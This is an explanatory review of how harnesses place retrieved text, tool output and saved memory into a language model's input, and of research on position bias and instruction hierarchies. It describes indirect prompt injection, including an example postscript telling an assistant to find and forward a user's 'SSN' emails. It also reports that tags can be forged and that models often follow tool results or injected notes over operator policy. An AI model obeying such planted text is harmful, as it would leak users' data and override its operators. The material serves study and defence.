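# How the placement and framing of retrieved context change what language models do and trust

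## What does a model see when software retrieves something for it?

A large language model is a program that computes a continuation of the text it is given. It keeps nothing from one call to the next. *AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of memory systems, calls such models natively stateless. Anything the model needs beyond what training fixed in its parameters must therefore be in the input for that call, including the question, the earlier conversation, a company's policy file or a note from last week. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, assembles this input, runs the tools that the model requests and stores the model's memory. Text that the harness fetches and adds to the input is called retrieved context.

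A harness can present the same sentence as a line from a document, the output of a program, or the model's own note from an earlier session. Researchers study how much this choice changes what the model believes and does, because models now edit code, send email and spend money based on such text.

### Tokens, messages and roles

A model's input is a single row of tokens, integers that each stand for a word or a piece of one. Developers send a list of messages, each with a role that names its source, and a chat template converts the list into this row by adding special tokens at the boundaries. In the template that OpenAI publishes for its open-weight gpt-oss models, each message consists of a start marker, the role's name, a marker that opens the content, the text and an end marker. Roles therefore reach the model only as a few extra tokens in the same row as the text, and the model has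 learned in training to give them weight.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, defines five message roles. System messages come from OpenAI, and developer messages come from whoever builds the application. User messages carry what people type and serve as a catch-all for data. Assistant messages hold the model's output, and tool messages hold the output of programs. The application sets the role, and developers may send assistant messages that the model never wrote. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a study of 12 harnesses, shows that other vendors divide the roles slightly differently. Anthropic has only user and assistant messages, with a separate field for the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start) and special blocks for tool results. Google's interface usually places a tool's response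 inside a user message.

The instruction hierarchy is a rule, taught in training, that system messages outrank user messages and user messages outrank tool results. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the higher-ranking message. In OpenAI's version, developer messages rank between system and user messages. Assistant messages, tool messages and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction gives them some.

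This describes what OpenAI wants, and the company concedes that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document. It revised the text in August 2026, and the changes listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) do not mention the authority levels. Anthropic and Google publish no ranking this explicit, but Li and colleagues found similar priorities in statements from both. Anthropic says it gives system instructions precedence over conflicting user instructions, and Google says it trains Gemini to keep to the user's request when retrieved data contains malicious instructions.

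### One request, step by step

Suppose an online shop runs an assistant that can issue refunds, and a customer asks for $620 back. The shop stores its policies as several thousand short passages. Before calling the model, the harness converts the customer's message into a vector, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that are close together, and compares it with the passages' vectors. This is the common form of retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up passages in an external store and adds them to the input before the model answers.

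The harness then keeps a few of the closest matches. Some systems also weigh other factors. Liang and colleagues, for example, describe an agent whose memory records include a timestamp and an importance score alongside the text. But a high similarity score shows only that a passage resembles the question, so an outdated policy can score as high as the current one. Space also limits how many matches the harness can include. In *Delivery, Not Storage*, Saha (2026) tested a memory system for coding agents and found that the index the harness added at launch had room for only three of the four relevant notes.

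The software then puts the chosen passages in a template, a fixed set of words that surrounds them. The template may be as plain as "Use these company documents to answer". Saha's system introduces its notes with "recorded by an AI session, not human-endorsed — verify". Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wraps its memory summary in a template file before adding it to the input, according to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Memory Internals* (2026). Almost all of the harnesses that Li and colleagues examined also put named tags around each piece of context to mark its start and end. These official-looking tags are ordinary text, so anyone who can write inside the tagged passage can also write a closing tag.

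Finally, the harness gives the wrapped text a role and a place in the list. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the full order for Codex. OpenAI's server puts the system message, the tool definitions and the base instructions first. A developer message about file and network permissions follows, then any developer instructions from the user's settings. The next two messages have the user role, but the user did not type them. One contains project instructions and the other describes the local environment. The user's actual request comes after them. If the model responds with a tool call, Codex runs the tool, appends the output and sends the whole list again.

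Codex adds new material to the end of the input because the server can reuse its earlier computation only if the start stays exactly the same. If the working directory changes during a session, Codex appends a message about the change and leaves the old description in place. A passage's position may therefore reflect an effort to save computation more than a judgment about the passage's importance.

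After all this, the model receives a sequence of tokens. The sequence includes the file name, author, date, similarity score and rejected passages only if the template spelled them out. The shop may have a complete record of a passage's provenance, meaning where it came from and how it changed on the way, and the model may still have none of that record.

### Four routes into the input

In the shop's case, the harness ran the search, and the model did not help choose the query. There is no standard role for passages retrieved this way, so the developer can put them in the system prompt or in a user message.

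The model gets a tool result by emitting a request, for example to open a file, and the harness returns the output in the tool role. In Codex, an identifier links each output to its request, so the input shows the model's request just before the output. A passage from a search that software ran beforehand comes without a request from the model.

Tools also bring in text from strangers, which is how prompt injection usually happens. In this attack, someone tries to make the model obey text as an instruction when it should treat that text as data. In the indirect form, the attacker plants the text in a web page, document or other source that the harness will fetch. In OpenAI's example, a pasted article on productivity has a postscript that asks the assistant to search the user's email for "SSN" and forward any matches.

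Coding agents load project files, the instruction files that people keep alongside their code, at the start of a session without any request. Codex reads AGENTS.md files from the top of the project down to the current folder and joins them in that order, up to 32 KiB by default. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* states that files nearer the current folder override earlier ones because they appear later in the input. Anthropic's Claude Code joins its CLAUDE.md files in the same order, but *How Claude remembers your project* warns that Claude may pick arbitrarily between contradictory rules. Claude Code adds files from subfolders later, when the model reads something in those folders.

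Unlike other retrieved text, saved memory is usually written by the model itself. A memory entry is text saved in one session and put back into the input in a later one. Claude Code saves entries during the session. Codex waits until a conversation has been idle for a while, then extracts notes from it in the background, according to OpenAI's *Memories*. Both condense what happened into short notes. This rewriting, called consolidation, can change the content as well as the length.

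A remembered fact may reach the model as part of its starting instructions or as a tool result, depending on which file it was saved in. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25KB of an index file, MEMORY.md, at the start of every conversation. The detailed notes stay in separate files until the model opens them with its ordinary file tools. According to *The Memory Architecture Playbook* (Vaughan, 2026), Codex adds a summary of up to 5,000 tokens to every session and searches a longer file when the summary isn't enough.

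The second of these depends on the model to initiate it, and Saha has some evidence that it often does not happen. He gave a coding agent running Claude Sonnet 5 a store with four notes relevant to its task, tools for reading them and guidance on using those tools. The agent made no memory calls in 114 turns. In two other runs, the harness inserted notes from the same store automatically, and the agent then looked up more of their content. Three runs are too few to establish a rate, but they help explain why ChatGPT, as Saha describes it, inserts memories automatically and offers no lookup tool, and why Anthropic's memory tool for developers comes with an instruction in capitals to check memory before doing anything else.

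### Where three products put memory

Li and colleagues analyzed the code of the 12 harnesses in their study and ran them to confirm which role each source of context receives. They use "memory files" for both instructions written by people and notes written by the model. The table separates them as far as the products do.

| Harness | Project instructions | Saved memory |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | AGENTS.md: user | Memory summary: developer |
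| Claude Code | CLAUDE.md: user | MEMORY.md: user. The separate memory of a subagent (a helper with its own input): system |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | GEMINI.md: system, or user if loaded during the session | Project memory, and the global GEMINI.md file to which the model can save notes: system |

Three companies with similar products use three different roles for the main agent's memory. Anthropic's documentation confirms the user role for CLAUDE.md but does not give a role for MEMORY.md, so that entry relies on the analysis by Li and colleagues. OpenAI's *Memories* (2026), a technical note in the Codex source code, supports the Codex entry by describing the reading step as "memory developer-instruction injection".

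Codex puts AGENTS.md in the user role and the memory summary in the developer role, which ranks higher. If a note written by the model contradicts the team's own file, the note takes priority under that hierarchy. This is odd because OpenAI's user documentation tells people to keep required team guidance in AGENTS.md and to treat memories as a helpful recall layer, and the memory feature is off by default.

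### One sentence in five places

Four things can change when text moves from one of these places to another: its position in the input (both within a message and across messages), its role, its label, and its wording. A label is the ordinary words that state where the text comes from or how far to trust it. Role and label are easy to confuse, and they can conflict. For example, Claude Code sends CLAUDE.md in a user message but wraps the contents in a tag named "system-reminder".

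In the shop's case, suppose the sentence is "refunds above $500 need no approval", which is false because the real policy requires a manager to approve any refund of that size. Here are five ways the sentence could reach the model.

| Version | Role | Position | Text in the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line in the system prompt | system | at the start | You handle refunds for this shop. Refunds above $500 need no approval. Keep replies short. |
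| Quoted document | user | just before the customer's question | The file refund-policy.pdf contains this passage: "Refunds above $500 need no approval." |
| Tool result | tool | after the model's search request | Search result 1, refund-policy.pdf, page 3: Refunds above $500 need no approval. |
| Saved note | developer, as in Codex, or user, as in Claude Code | after the standing instructions | Notes you saved in earlier sessions: Refunds above $500 need no approval. |
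| Earlier assistant reply | assistant | a few messages back | Refunds above $500 need no approval. |

The *Model Spec* gives the system prompt authority, but by default gives none to the quoted document, the tool result or the earlier reply. A shop using OpenAI's models would send its system prompt as a developer message, which still outranks the customer. The saved note is harder to handle, because under OpenAI's rules an instruction in unquoted text takes on the authority of the message that contains it. Suppose that a customer once claimed in a chat that large refunds need no approval, and the model wrote this down as a fact. In a harness that places memory where Codex does, the customer's claim now has the same rank as the shop's own instructions. Its source authority, meaning what the text is entitled to decide given who supplied it, has not risen, so the customer still cannot waive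 the manager's approval.

The hierarchy does little to help here because the sentence reports a policy rather than giving an order. A model that properly refuses to take orders from tool results may still rely on them for facts, since that is why it ran the search. If it believes the reported policy, it no longer sees an obstacle to paying out $620, and it can treat the payment as permitted without having taken an order from the tool result.

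The five versions also show why comparisons between placements are hard to interpret. If the assistant paid out more often with the system-prompt line than with the tool result, the cause could be the role, the earlier position or the missing file name. The example keeps the sentence's wording fixed, but real memory systems usually rewrite it during consolidation. Testing the role alone would require changing the role marker and leaving every other token in place, and only some experiments come close. The formats make this difficult, because a tool result normally has to follow the call that requested it and a system prompt normally comes first.

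## Does it matter where in the input a passage sits?

Moving text can change four things, and position is the easiest of them to test alone, because a researcher can reorder the passages inside one message without changing their wording, their labels or the message's role. Most of this research measures whether a model finds and uses a fact. Order can also affect which of two conflicting instructions a model follows, but that is a separate problem.

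### Lost in the middle

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which contained the answer. The others were distractors that a search system had rated as highly relevant to the question. They moved the answer passage to different places in the list, kept the question at the end, and counted a response as correct if it contained an accepted answer. The table gives the percentage correct on 2,655 questions with 20 passages.

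| Model | Answer 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | No passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 56.1 |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 35.0 |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 48.3 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 31.5 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell 22 points when the passage containing the answer moved from first place to tenth. With the answer in tenth place, the model did slightly worse than when it received no passages and had to rely on its training. Accuracy follows a U-shaped curve, higher when the answer is near the start or end of the input than when it is in the middle. Researchers call the advantage at the start "primacy" and the advantage at the end "recency". Even in 2023, the size of the effect depended heavily on the model, and the gap between the best and worst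 positions was only about 4 points for Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct.

The U-shaped pattern remained when Liu and colleagues shuffled the distractors and told the models that the order was random, which they did to check whether the models had simply learned to expect the best search result first. It also remained when the distractors were random Wikipedia passages, which are easier to rule out. In a second task, the models only had to find one identifier in a long list of random pairs and copy out its partner. Claude-1.3 did this almost perfectly, but a long-input version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% accuracy at its worst position in a list of 300 pairs. Copying takes no reasoning, so at least part of the difficulty was in locating the text.

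### Newer models and longer inputs

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best current evidence. It repeats the 20-passage design with models from 1.7 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters, using 500 questions in each of four languages and putting the answer in the same five places. The table shows the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst positions, without extended reasoning.

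| Model | Average | English | Spanish | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.0 | 6.8 | 9.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.3 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 1.2 |

Most of the models still do somewhat better when the answer is at either end of the input, but the 22-point drop is gone. The remaining gaps may overstate the effect of position, because the best and worst scores would differ by chance even if position made no difference. GPT-5.2's English gap is about ten questions out of 500. But some of the improvement may come from an easier test, since the distractors were random documents from the same dataset rather than the search results that Liu and colleagues used.

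Li, Li and colleagues found that accuracy varied less with a passage's position when two DeepSeek models wrote out a long chain of reasoning before answering. They then looked at 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with reasoning than without. In about two thirds of them, the reasoning had helped the model reconcile conflicting documents or pick out the relevant one.

Small models remain more sensitive to position. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) tested Google's Gemma-3-4B on the 2023 data and found that position made more difference than the number of documents, though the test used only 40 questions. Large models are also unsteady on some tasks. In a multiple-choice test in Chinese, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 20.8 points depending on which letter marked the correct option, compared with 3.6 points in English.

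These figures are a rough guide to interpreting experiments on roles and labels, where position often changes too. If a strong model uses a fact 2 points more often when it appears in the system prompt than in a tool result, position alone could explain the difference, but a 30-point difference would need another explanation.

That measure comes from fairly short inputs, and the pattern changes as the input grows. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (Veseli, Chibane and colleagues, 2025) measured input length as a share of the context window, the most text a model can take in at once. It tested six open models with windows from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. The relevant text went at the start, middle or end of irrelevant padding, and together they filled between 6% and 100% of the window.

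When the input filled up to about half the context window, the models showed the familiar U-shaped pattern, doing better with passages at the start or end than in the middle. As the input grew beyond that, the advantage of the start faded but the advantage of the end remained. When the window was full, the models usually did best with passages at the end, then the middle, then the start. This helps explain why earlier studies disagreed, since those that found the U-shaped pattern had mostly used short inputs. *HELMET* (2024), a benchmark with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, had already found that models did best with text nearest the end and often did better with text in the middle than at the start.

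Veseli and colleagues also paired each reasoning question with a simpler one that asked only for a fact needed to answer it. Llama-3.3-70B got 74% of the reasoning questions right when it had answered the simpler question correctly, and 35% when it had not. When it had found the fact, position made almost no further difference. So position bias seems to affect mainly whether the model finds the fact, as the identifier task also suggested.

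Harnesses such as Codex load project files and saved memory near the start of a coding agent's context window, which then fills up over a long session. If agents behave like the models in these tests, they will use facts from those files less reliably late in the session than early in it. None of these studies tested this directly.

How accuracy varies with position also depends on the task. In *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, accuracy on word-level and paragraph-level questions was highest near the start and end of the input, but most models did best in the middle on a task that asks for a missing sentence. *MGAL* attributes that peak to models matching surface wording rather than to good comprehension.

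### Why order matters less in real retrieval

In the experiments described so far, one passage contains the answer and the researcher chooses where to put it. A real search may return several useful passages or none, along with some that are convincing but wrong. *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) asked how the position of those misleading passages changes their effect.

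A model received each irrelevant passage with the question and an instruction to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage held no answer. The passage's score is the probability that the model answers anyway. Passages scoring above 0.8 count as hard distractors, and over 60% of questions had at least one among the top ten results. Better search systems found both more useful passages and more harmful distractors.

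Hard distractors also show a U-shaped position effect. They misled Qwen 2.5 7B with a probability of 36–44% at the start or end of the list, compared with 28–34% in the middle. Suppose the shop's search returns the current refund policy and an outdated one, both with high similarity scores. Putting the top results at the edges makes the model more likely to use the current policy but also more likely to use the outdated one, so the two effects largely cancel.

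Even under controlled conditions, position had only a modest effect. With five passages and only weak distractors, moving the relevant passage changed the model's accuracy by less than 4 points, from 79.0% to 82.7%. Adding one hard distractor lowered accuracy by about 6 points on average, so which passages the search returned mattered more than their order.

*Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result on a larger scale. They tested 11 models on 1,500 questions with between 5 and 100 retrieved documents. They arranged the documents in the search system's order, in reverse and at random. Average accuracy was about the same for all three orders. GPT-4o and o3-mini did best with the original order, while the other models did slightly better with the reverse order, which puts the top result next to the question.

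A model's average results can be similar across orders even when its results on individual questions change. Cao and colleagues measured these changes with an order-robustness score, 1 − 2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of a question's results across the three orders. A question with the same result in all three scores 1. If answers are graded only as right or wrong, a question whose result changes with the order scores about 0.06. Every model averaged above 0.8, but with right-or-wrong grading, an average of 0.8 would mean that order changed the result for about a fifth of questions.

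Choosing the best of the three answers to each question would have raised accuracy considerably, though some of that gain would come from having three attempts, regardless of passage order. Still, a shop's assistant could be equally accurate on average under any passage order, yet grant a particular customer a refund under one order and refuse it under another.

### What produces the pattern

Current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that move information between tokens through attention. For each token, a layer assigns weights that add up to 1 to the tokens available to it, then combines their contents in those proportions. In most models, attention is causal, meaning that only the token itself and earlier tokens are available.

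Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that causal attention builds up an advantage for early text. Three tokens are enough to see why. Suppose that attention is always spread evenly:

- The first token can draw only on itself, so it never changes.
- After one layer, the second token is half itself and half the first, and the third is an equal mix of all three.
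- In the next layer the third token averages all three again, but now the second already contains some of the first. The third token ends up as 61% first token, 28% second and 11% itself.

With enough layers the share of the first token approaches 100%, whatever the text says. Real models don't go that far. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, trace the difference to residual connections, which carry a token's existing content past the attention step and add the new material to it. In their model each layer applies the matrix

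R = (1 − λ)I + λA

where A holds the attention weights, I leaves every token as it was, and λ is the share that comes from attention. Multiplying the matrices of all the layers gives the influence of each input token on the last one. With λ at one half, the third token in the example ends up after two layers as 32% first token, 24% second and 44% itself. That is already a small U.

Position encoding, which gives a transformer's attention mechanism information about token order, strengthens the bias toward recent text. ALiBi subtracts a penalty from the attention score between two tokens in proportion to the distance between them. Rotary encoding rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle that depends on position, so the score depends on how far apart the tokens are. Wu and colleagues showed that both methods reduce attention to distant tokens within a layer, which counteracts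 the growing influence of early text across layers.

Herasimchyk and colleagues compared their predictions with the measured influence of input tokens across 30 model-dataset pairs. The average mismatch was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for the theory without residual connections. They claim that these forces often combine into a U-shaped curve, but not that every transformer must produce one.

*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) found that in four older models, the importance of recent positions grew from layer to layer, while that of early positions peaked in the early layers. This looks like the opposite of what Wu and colleagues predict because the two groups measured different things. Rahimi and colleagues measured how much each position matters at a given layer, and by the late layers the last positions already contain information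 from earlier ones. Their importance profiles stayed almost the same when they scrambled the words, with correlations above 0.99, so in these short texts the bias did not depend on meaning.

The layout of the input also matters. In *Attention Basin*, Yi, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured the attention from the question's tokens to each document in a list. In all ten models they tested, the first and last documents received the most. The pattern disappeared when they removed punctuation, capital letters and markers such as "Document [1]", so that the documents ran together. It had apparently depended on the input being laid out as a list of separate documents. This is hard to explain by token order alone, and the explanations based on token order and on layout may describe effects at different scales.

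Training could also be responsible. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) proposes that long training texts do too little to teach a model that any position may hold crucial information. Fine-tuning on instructions, which usually come at the start of the input, is unlikely to be the main cause. Liu and colleagues found the U-shaped pattern in the base version of MPT-30B, which had no such tuning, and the gap between its best and worst positions was nearly 10 points, larger than in the fine-tuned version.

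### Which explanations researchers have tested by changing the cause

The experiment on document markers changed the input directly and shows that markers shape attention. It doesn't show whether removing them would even out accuracy, and text without punctuation is harder to read anyway. Yi and colleagues also tried every order of two useful documents and one useless document. Accuracy was higher when the useful ones got the most attention, but position changed along with attention in every case, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

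*Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* fine-tuned Mistral-7B on synthetic questions whose answers depended on segments of about 128 tokens, set within texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The resulting model, FILM-7B, lost much less information from the middle of its input. Training can therefore reduce the bias, but this result does not show that a lack of such training caused it.

Causal attention is harder to test, because researchers can't switch it off in a trained model and expect the model to work. In controlled experiments by Wu and colleagues, adding attention layers amplified the bias toward early text, and position encoding partly offset it. The other evidence comes from comparing different kinds of model. Flan-UL2 reads its input with attention in both directions. In tests by Liu and colleagues, its score varied by only 1.9 points across positions when inputs were no longer than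 those it was trained on, but the U-shaped pattern returned on longer inputs.

*Prefilling-dLLM* (2026) tested Dream-7B, a diffusion language model that also uses attention in both directions. The model answered perfectly wherever the passage sat in inputs of up to 4,000 tokens, twice its training length. On longer inputs, it favored text near the answer and showed no advantage for text at the start. This fits the idea that causal attention produces primacy. But these models differ from ordinary ones in more than attention, and a perfect score at every position may only mean the task was too easy to reveal a bias.

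### Reordering and other remedies

If models make better use of the beginning and end of the input, a harness could put the best passages there. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still lists this among its remedies. Yi and colleagues tested this placement against their own method, AttnRank, which uses about 400 sample inputs to measure how much attention a model gives to each position in a list. It then assigns documents to positions in order, with the most relevant document in the position that gets the most attention. Cuconasu and colleagues tried a similar method that ranks positions by measured accuracy.

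The table gives the percentage of correct answers with five retrieved passages. The first two columns average results across the ten models in *Attention Basin*, the largest of which had 13 billion parameters. The last column averages results across the four models that Cuconasu and colleagues tested, the largest of which had 70 billion.

| Order of passages | Yi and colleagues, HotpotQA | Yi and colleagues, 2WikiMultiHopQA | Cuconasu and colleagues |
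|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.6 | 32.8 | 70.6 |
| Best first | 42.6 | 32.9 | 69.4 |
| Best last, next to the question | 43.6 | 34.5 | 70.8 |
| Best at both ends | 42.9 | 32.1 | not tested |
| Matched to the model's measured preferences | 44.7 | 34.7 | 70.7 |

Placing the best passages at both ends did about as well as random order on one dataset and slightly worse on the other. AttnRank gained about 2 points over random order, but on the second dataset, putting the best passage last achieved nearly all of that gain. Cuconasu and colleagues found that no order had a significant advantage over shuffling. AttnRank also requires access to the model's attention weights, which companies that sell models through an interface do not normally provide. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) used attention to sort documents by relevance after estimating the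 position bias from the same input, and found that correcting for the bias was not enough.

Putting the best passage last looks like a sensible default for smaller models. It takes no extra effort, and it matches the preference that Cao and colleagues saw in most of the smaller models they tested. The gain is probably a point or two at best, and GPT-4o and o3-mini did better with the original order.

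Another easy remedy is to put the question both before and after the passages. Under causal attention, a question can't influence how the model processes passages that come before it. Repeating the question brought every model close to a perfect score in the identifier task but barely changed the pattern in the ordinary question-answering test. Extended reasoning works better on current models but takes more time and computation for each answer. Training like FILM-7B's adds no time or computation per answer, but it requires fine-tuning the model, which Yi and colleagues warn can harm its performance on other tasks.

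A more radical remedy removes the list. Chen, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *BERAG*, have the model read the question with each document separately and then combine the predictions for each next token:

P(next token) = Σₖ P(next token | question, document k, answer so far) × P(document k | question, answer so far)

The second factor is a weight for each document, which rises when the earlier words of the answer were likely given that document. Since no document comes before another, their order cannot affect the answer.

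On a set of questions about images, the score of a Qwen3-VL model with ordinary fine-tuning peaked at 59.4 with five documents and fell to 55.5 with fifty. The BERAG version rose to 71.8 with fifty. The two versions were also trained differently, so position may explain only part of the difference. BERAG needs its own fine-tuning, but it ran faster than the usual approach when a added step dropped low-weight documents. The model never reads two documents together, so it cannot, for example, compare the dates of an old refund policy and a new one, which a shop may need it to do.

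## Does text in the system prompt carry more weight than the same text elsewhere?

Position mainly affects whether a model finds a fact. Roles are supposed to determine which of two conflicting instructions a model follows, and a developer who puts a rule in the system prompt expects it to override conflicting instructions elsewhere.

The answer depends heavily on the model. In an experiment with 14 open-weight models, an operator's policy was sent first, in the highest role available. When later text conflicted with the policy, 12 of the models followed the later text in most cases. The other two, which OpenAI had trained to rank messages by role, followed the policy in most cases. The experiment included no closed models.

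### What the companies intend

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compared the language models of the time to a computer on which every program runs with full privileges, because text from a stranger could direct the model just as the developer's instructions could. Operating systems prevent this by giving programs different levels of access, and Wallace and colleagues proposed ranking system, user and tool messages in a similar way. They created examples of conflicts between the three levels and trained GPT-3.5 to resolve them. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Bolliger and Jäger, 2026) describes this as the first attempt to solve the problem through training.

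Ordinary training data can also teach a model to favor the system prompt, even without examples designed for that purpose. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Context Gets Root* that models now learn largely from conversations with marked roles, in which the assistant almost always obeys the system prompt.

OpenAI's October 2025 *Model Spec* adds two levels to the ranking of system, developer and user messages. Root rules rank above all three. They appear only in OpenAI's own policies, and no message can override them. Guidelines rank below user messages, and a model may drop them because of context alone. When two instructions have the same level, the later one replaces the earlier one.

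Only unquoted text takes on the authority of the message that contains it. A retrieved instruction that the shop pastes into its developer message therefore has the developer's authority if it is plain text, but no authority if it is in quotation marks.

OpenAI announced a revised Model Spec on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The revision updates the chain of command, OpenAI's name for the ranking. It also adds a subsection on how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

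Anthropic likewise puts system instructions above conflicting user instructions, but it publishes no ranking this detailed.

### Separating role from position and label

A system prompt usually differs from a user message in position, role and label at once. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) kept the wording of each instruction fixed and varied how it reached the model.

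The study used 1,080 scenarios. There are 240 for each of four tasks: choosing which tool to call first, choosing where to write a file, formatting output, and ordering three steps. The other 120 ask whether to carry out a restricted action. Each scenario has up to five instructions, and no reply can follow all of them. In one, the model must write out account data, and each instruction gives a different way to capitalize and join the words in field names. Code checks which instruction the reply followed, so no other model has to judge it.

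The instructions come from five sources:

- The operator, meaning the business that runs the assistant, has a policy in the system message under the line "Operator policy for this deployment."
- The repository's configuration is in the same system message, under its own label.
- The user's instruction is a plain user message with no label.
- A tool result comes back from a call that reads a configuration file.
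- A saved memory note is in a user message under the line "Your saved note from an earlier session."

For gpt-oss, the first two go in the developer message. When Qwen3-8B received all five instructions in the account-data scenario, it followed the one in the tool result, which should have had the least authority under the instruction hierarchy. It read the configuration again and named the fields.

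The 14 models have between 0.6 billion and 122 billion parameters. Five belong to Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, seven to its successor Qwen 3.5, and two are OpenAI's gpt-oss models. Laddha and colleagues ran each Qwen model with extended reasoning off and on, but gpt-oss always reasons, so there were 26 configurations. They scored 1,887,356 replies. They wrote down their findings from Qwen 3 before calculating any results for the other two families, which makes it less likely that the patterns they found are due to chance.

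The table gives the range across each family's configurations. The first three rows are percentages of "decided" replies, meaning those that followed one of the competing instructions. The last row is a difference in percentage points.

| Comparison | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of two lines wins, both in one message | 72–90 | 80–95 | 75–76 |
| First of two lines wins, in separate messages | 25–48 | 23–63 | 53 |
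| Operator's policy, sent first, beats a later line | 6–17 | 12–42 | 63–76 |
| Effect of the real system or developer role, compared with labeled user text, in tool and file tasks | −49 to −6 | −30 to −9 | −14 to −11 |

### Order within and across messages

The first two rows compare the user's instruction with the memory note. Whichever came first won 72–95% of the time when both were in the same message as the task, but only 23–63% of the time when each had its own message. With separate messages, the later one won more often in 16 of the 26 configurations. Coming first was also an advantage inside the system message, where the earlier of the operator's policy and the repository's configuration won 64–89% of the time.

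Splitting the message lowered the first line's share by 20 to 61 points, far more than the few points by which position changes a current model's ability to find a fact. The inputs are also short, so the models very probably registered both lines, and the arrangement influenced which one they acted on.

The results for gpt-oss also differ from OpenAI's stated rule. The user's instruction and the memory note both have the user role here, so under the rule the later one should replace the earlier one. In a single message, the gpt-oss models followed the first line about three times as often as the second. When the lines were in separate messages, the models followed each about equally often.

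If a harness joins a team's instructions and the model's saved notes into one system message and the two contradict each other, whichever comes first has a large advantage in all of these models. Just moving the notes to a later message could reverse the outcome on many Qwen models.

### When the operator's policy meets later text

All 24 Qwen configurations followed the operator's policy less than half the time when a later line conflicted with it. On Qwen 3, a preference for the latest message doesn't fully explain this. When the user's line, the tool result and the memory note conflicted with each other, tested in both orders, Qwen 3 followed the earlier line 11–31% of the time. It followed the operator's policy over a later line only 6–17% of the time.

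The gpt-oss models did much better, following the operator's policy in 63% of decided replies for the 20-billion-parameter version and 76% for the 120-billion one. This fits their training, which taught them to rank system messages over developer messages and developer messages over user messages. But gpt-oss also differs from Qwen in its chat format and in how the researchers ran it, so the comparison does not prove that the training caused the difference.

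Those percentages also leave out replies that followed neither instruction. Among all usable replies, the smaller gpt-oss model followed the policy 35% of the time and the larger one 51%. Combined with the earlier percentages, this implies that they followed neither instruction in roughly 45% and 33% of replies. In many of these, the model took no action. Inaction may be harmless when the task is to choose a file location, but the models were still far from reliably following the policy.

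Moving the policy to a later message helped. On Qwen 3, sending it after the competing line raised its success by 20 to 48 points, though even then it won a majority in only 3 of 10 configurations. Both gpt-oss models followed a late developer message about 88% of the time. Qwen 3.5 could not be tested this way because its chat template rejects a system message that does not come first. Laddha and colleagues suggest testing a late policy on Qwen 3 and gpt-oss, but they warn that the preference for recent text also favors injected instructions. An attacker's line in a tool result usually arrives late in the conversation anyway.

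### The same policy as a system message and as labeled text

To test the effect of the message role more directly, Laddha and colleagues sent the operator's policy first, either in the real system message (the developer message for gpt-oss) or in a user message with the same label and wording. If models respect the hierarchy, the system-message version should do better.

In tasks that involved choosing a tool or writing a file, models followed the policy less often when it was in the system prompt, even though that role is supposed to give it more authority. This happened in all 26 configurations, with gaps of 6 to 49 points.

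Laddha and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment changes both the policy's message role and its distance from the tool definitions, so it cannot show which one lowered the policy's success. Before a model can use tools, the harness has to supply their definitions, a list of names, descriptions and expected inputs. The chat formats of all three model families put that list in the system or developer part of the input. A policy in the system message therefore sits beside the definitions, while the labeled version in a user message comes after them.

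The formatting tasks offer some evidence that the definitions cause the drop, since these tasks provide no tools for doing the task and none of the 26 configurations showed the drop. But the definitions cannot fully explain the gpt-oss results. The tasks about ordering steps and restricted actions do come with tools, and there the gpt-oss models followed the policy 19 to 26 points more often when it was in the developer message. Something about choosing a particular tool or file location seems to matter as well.

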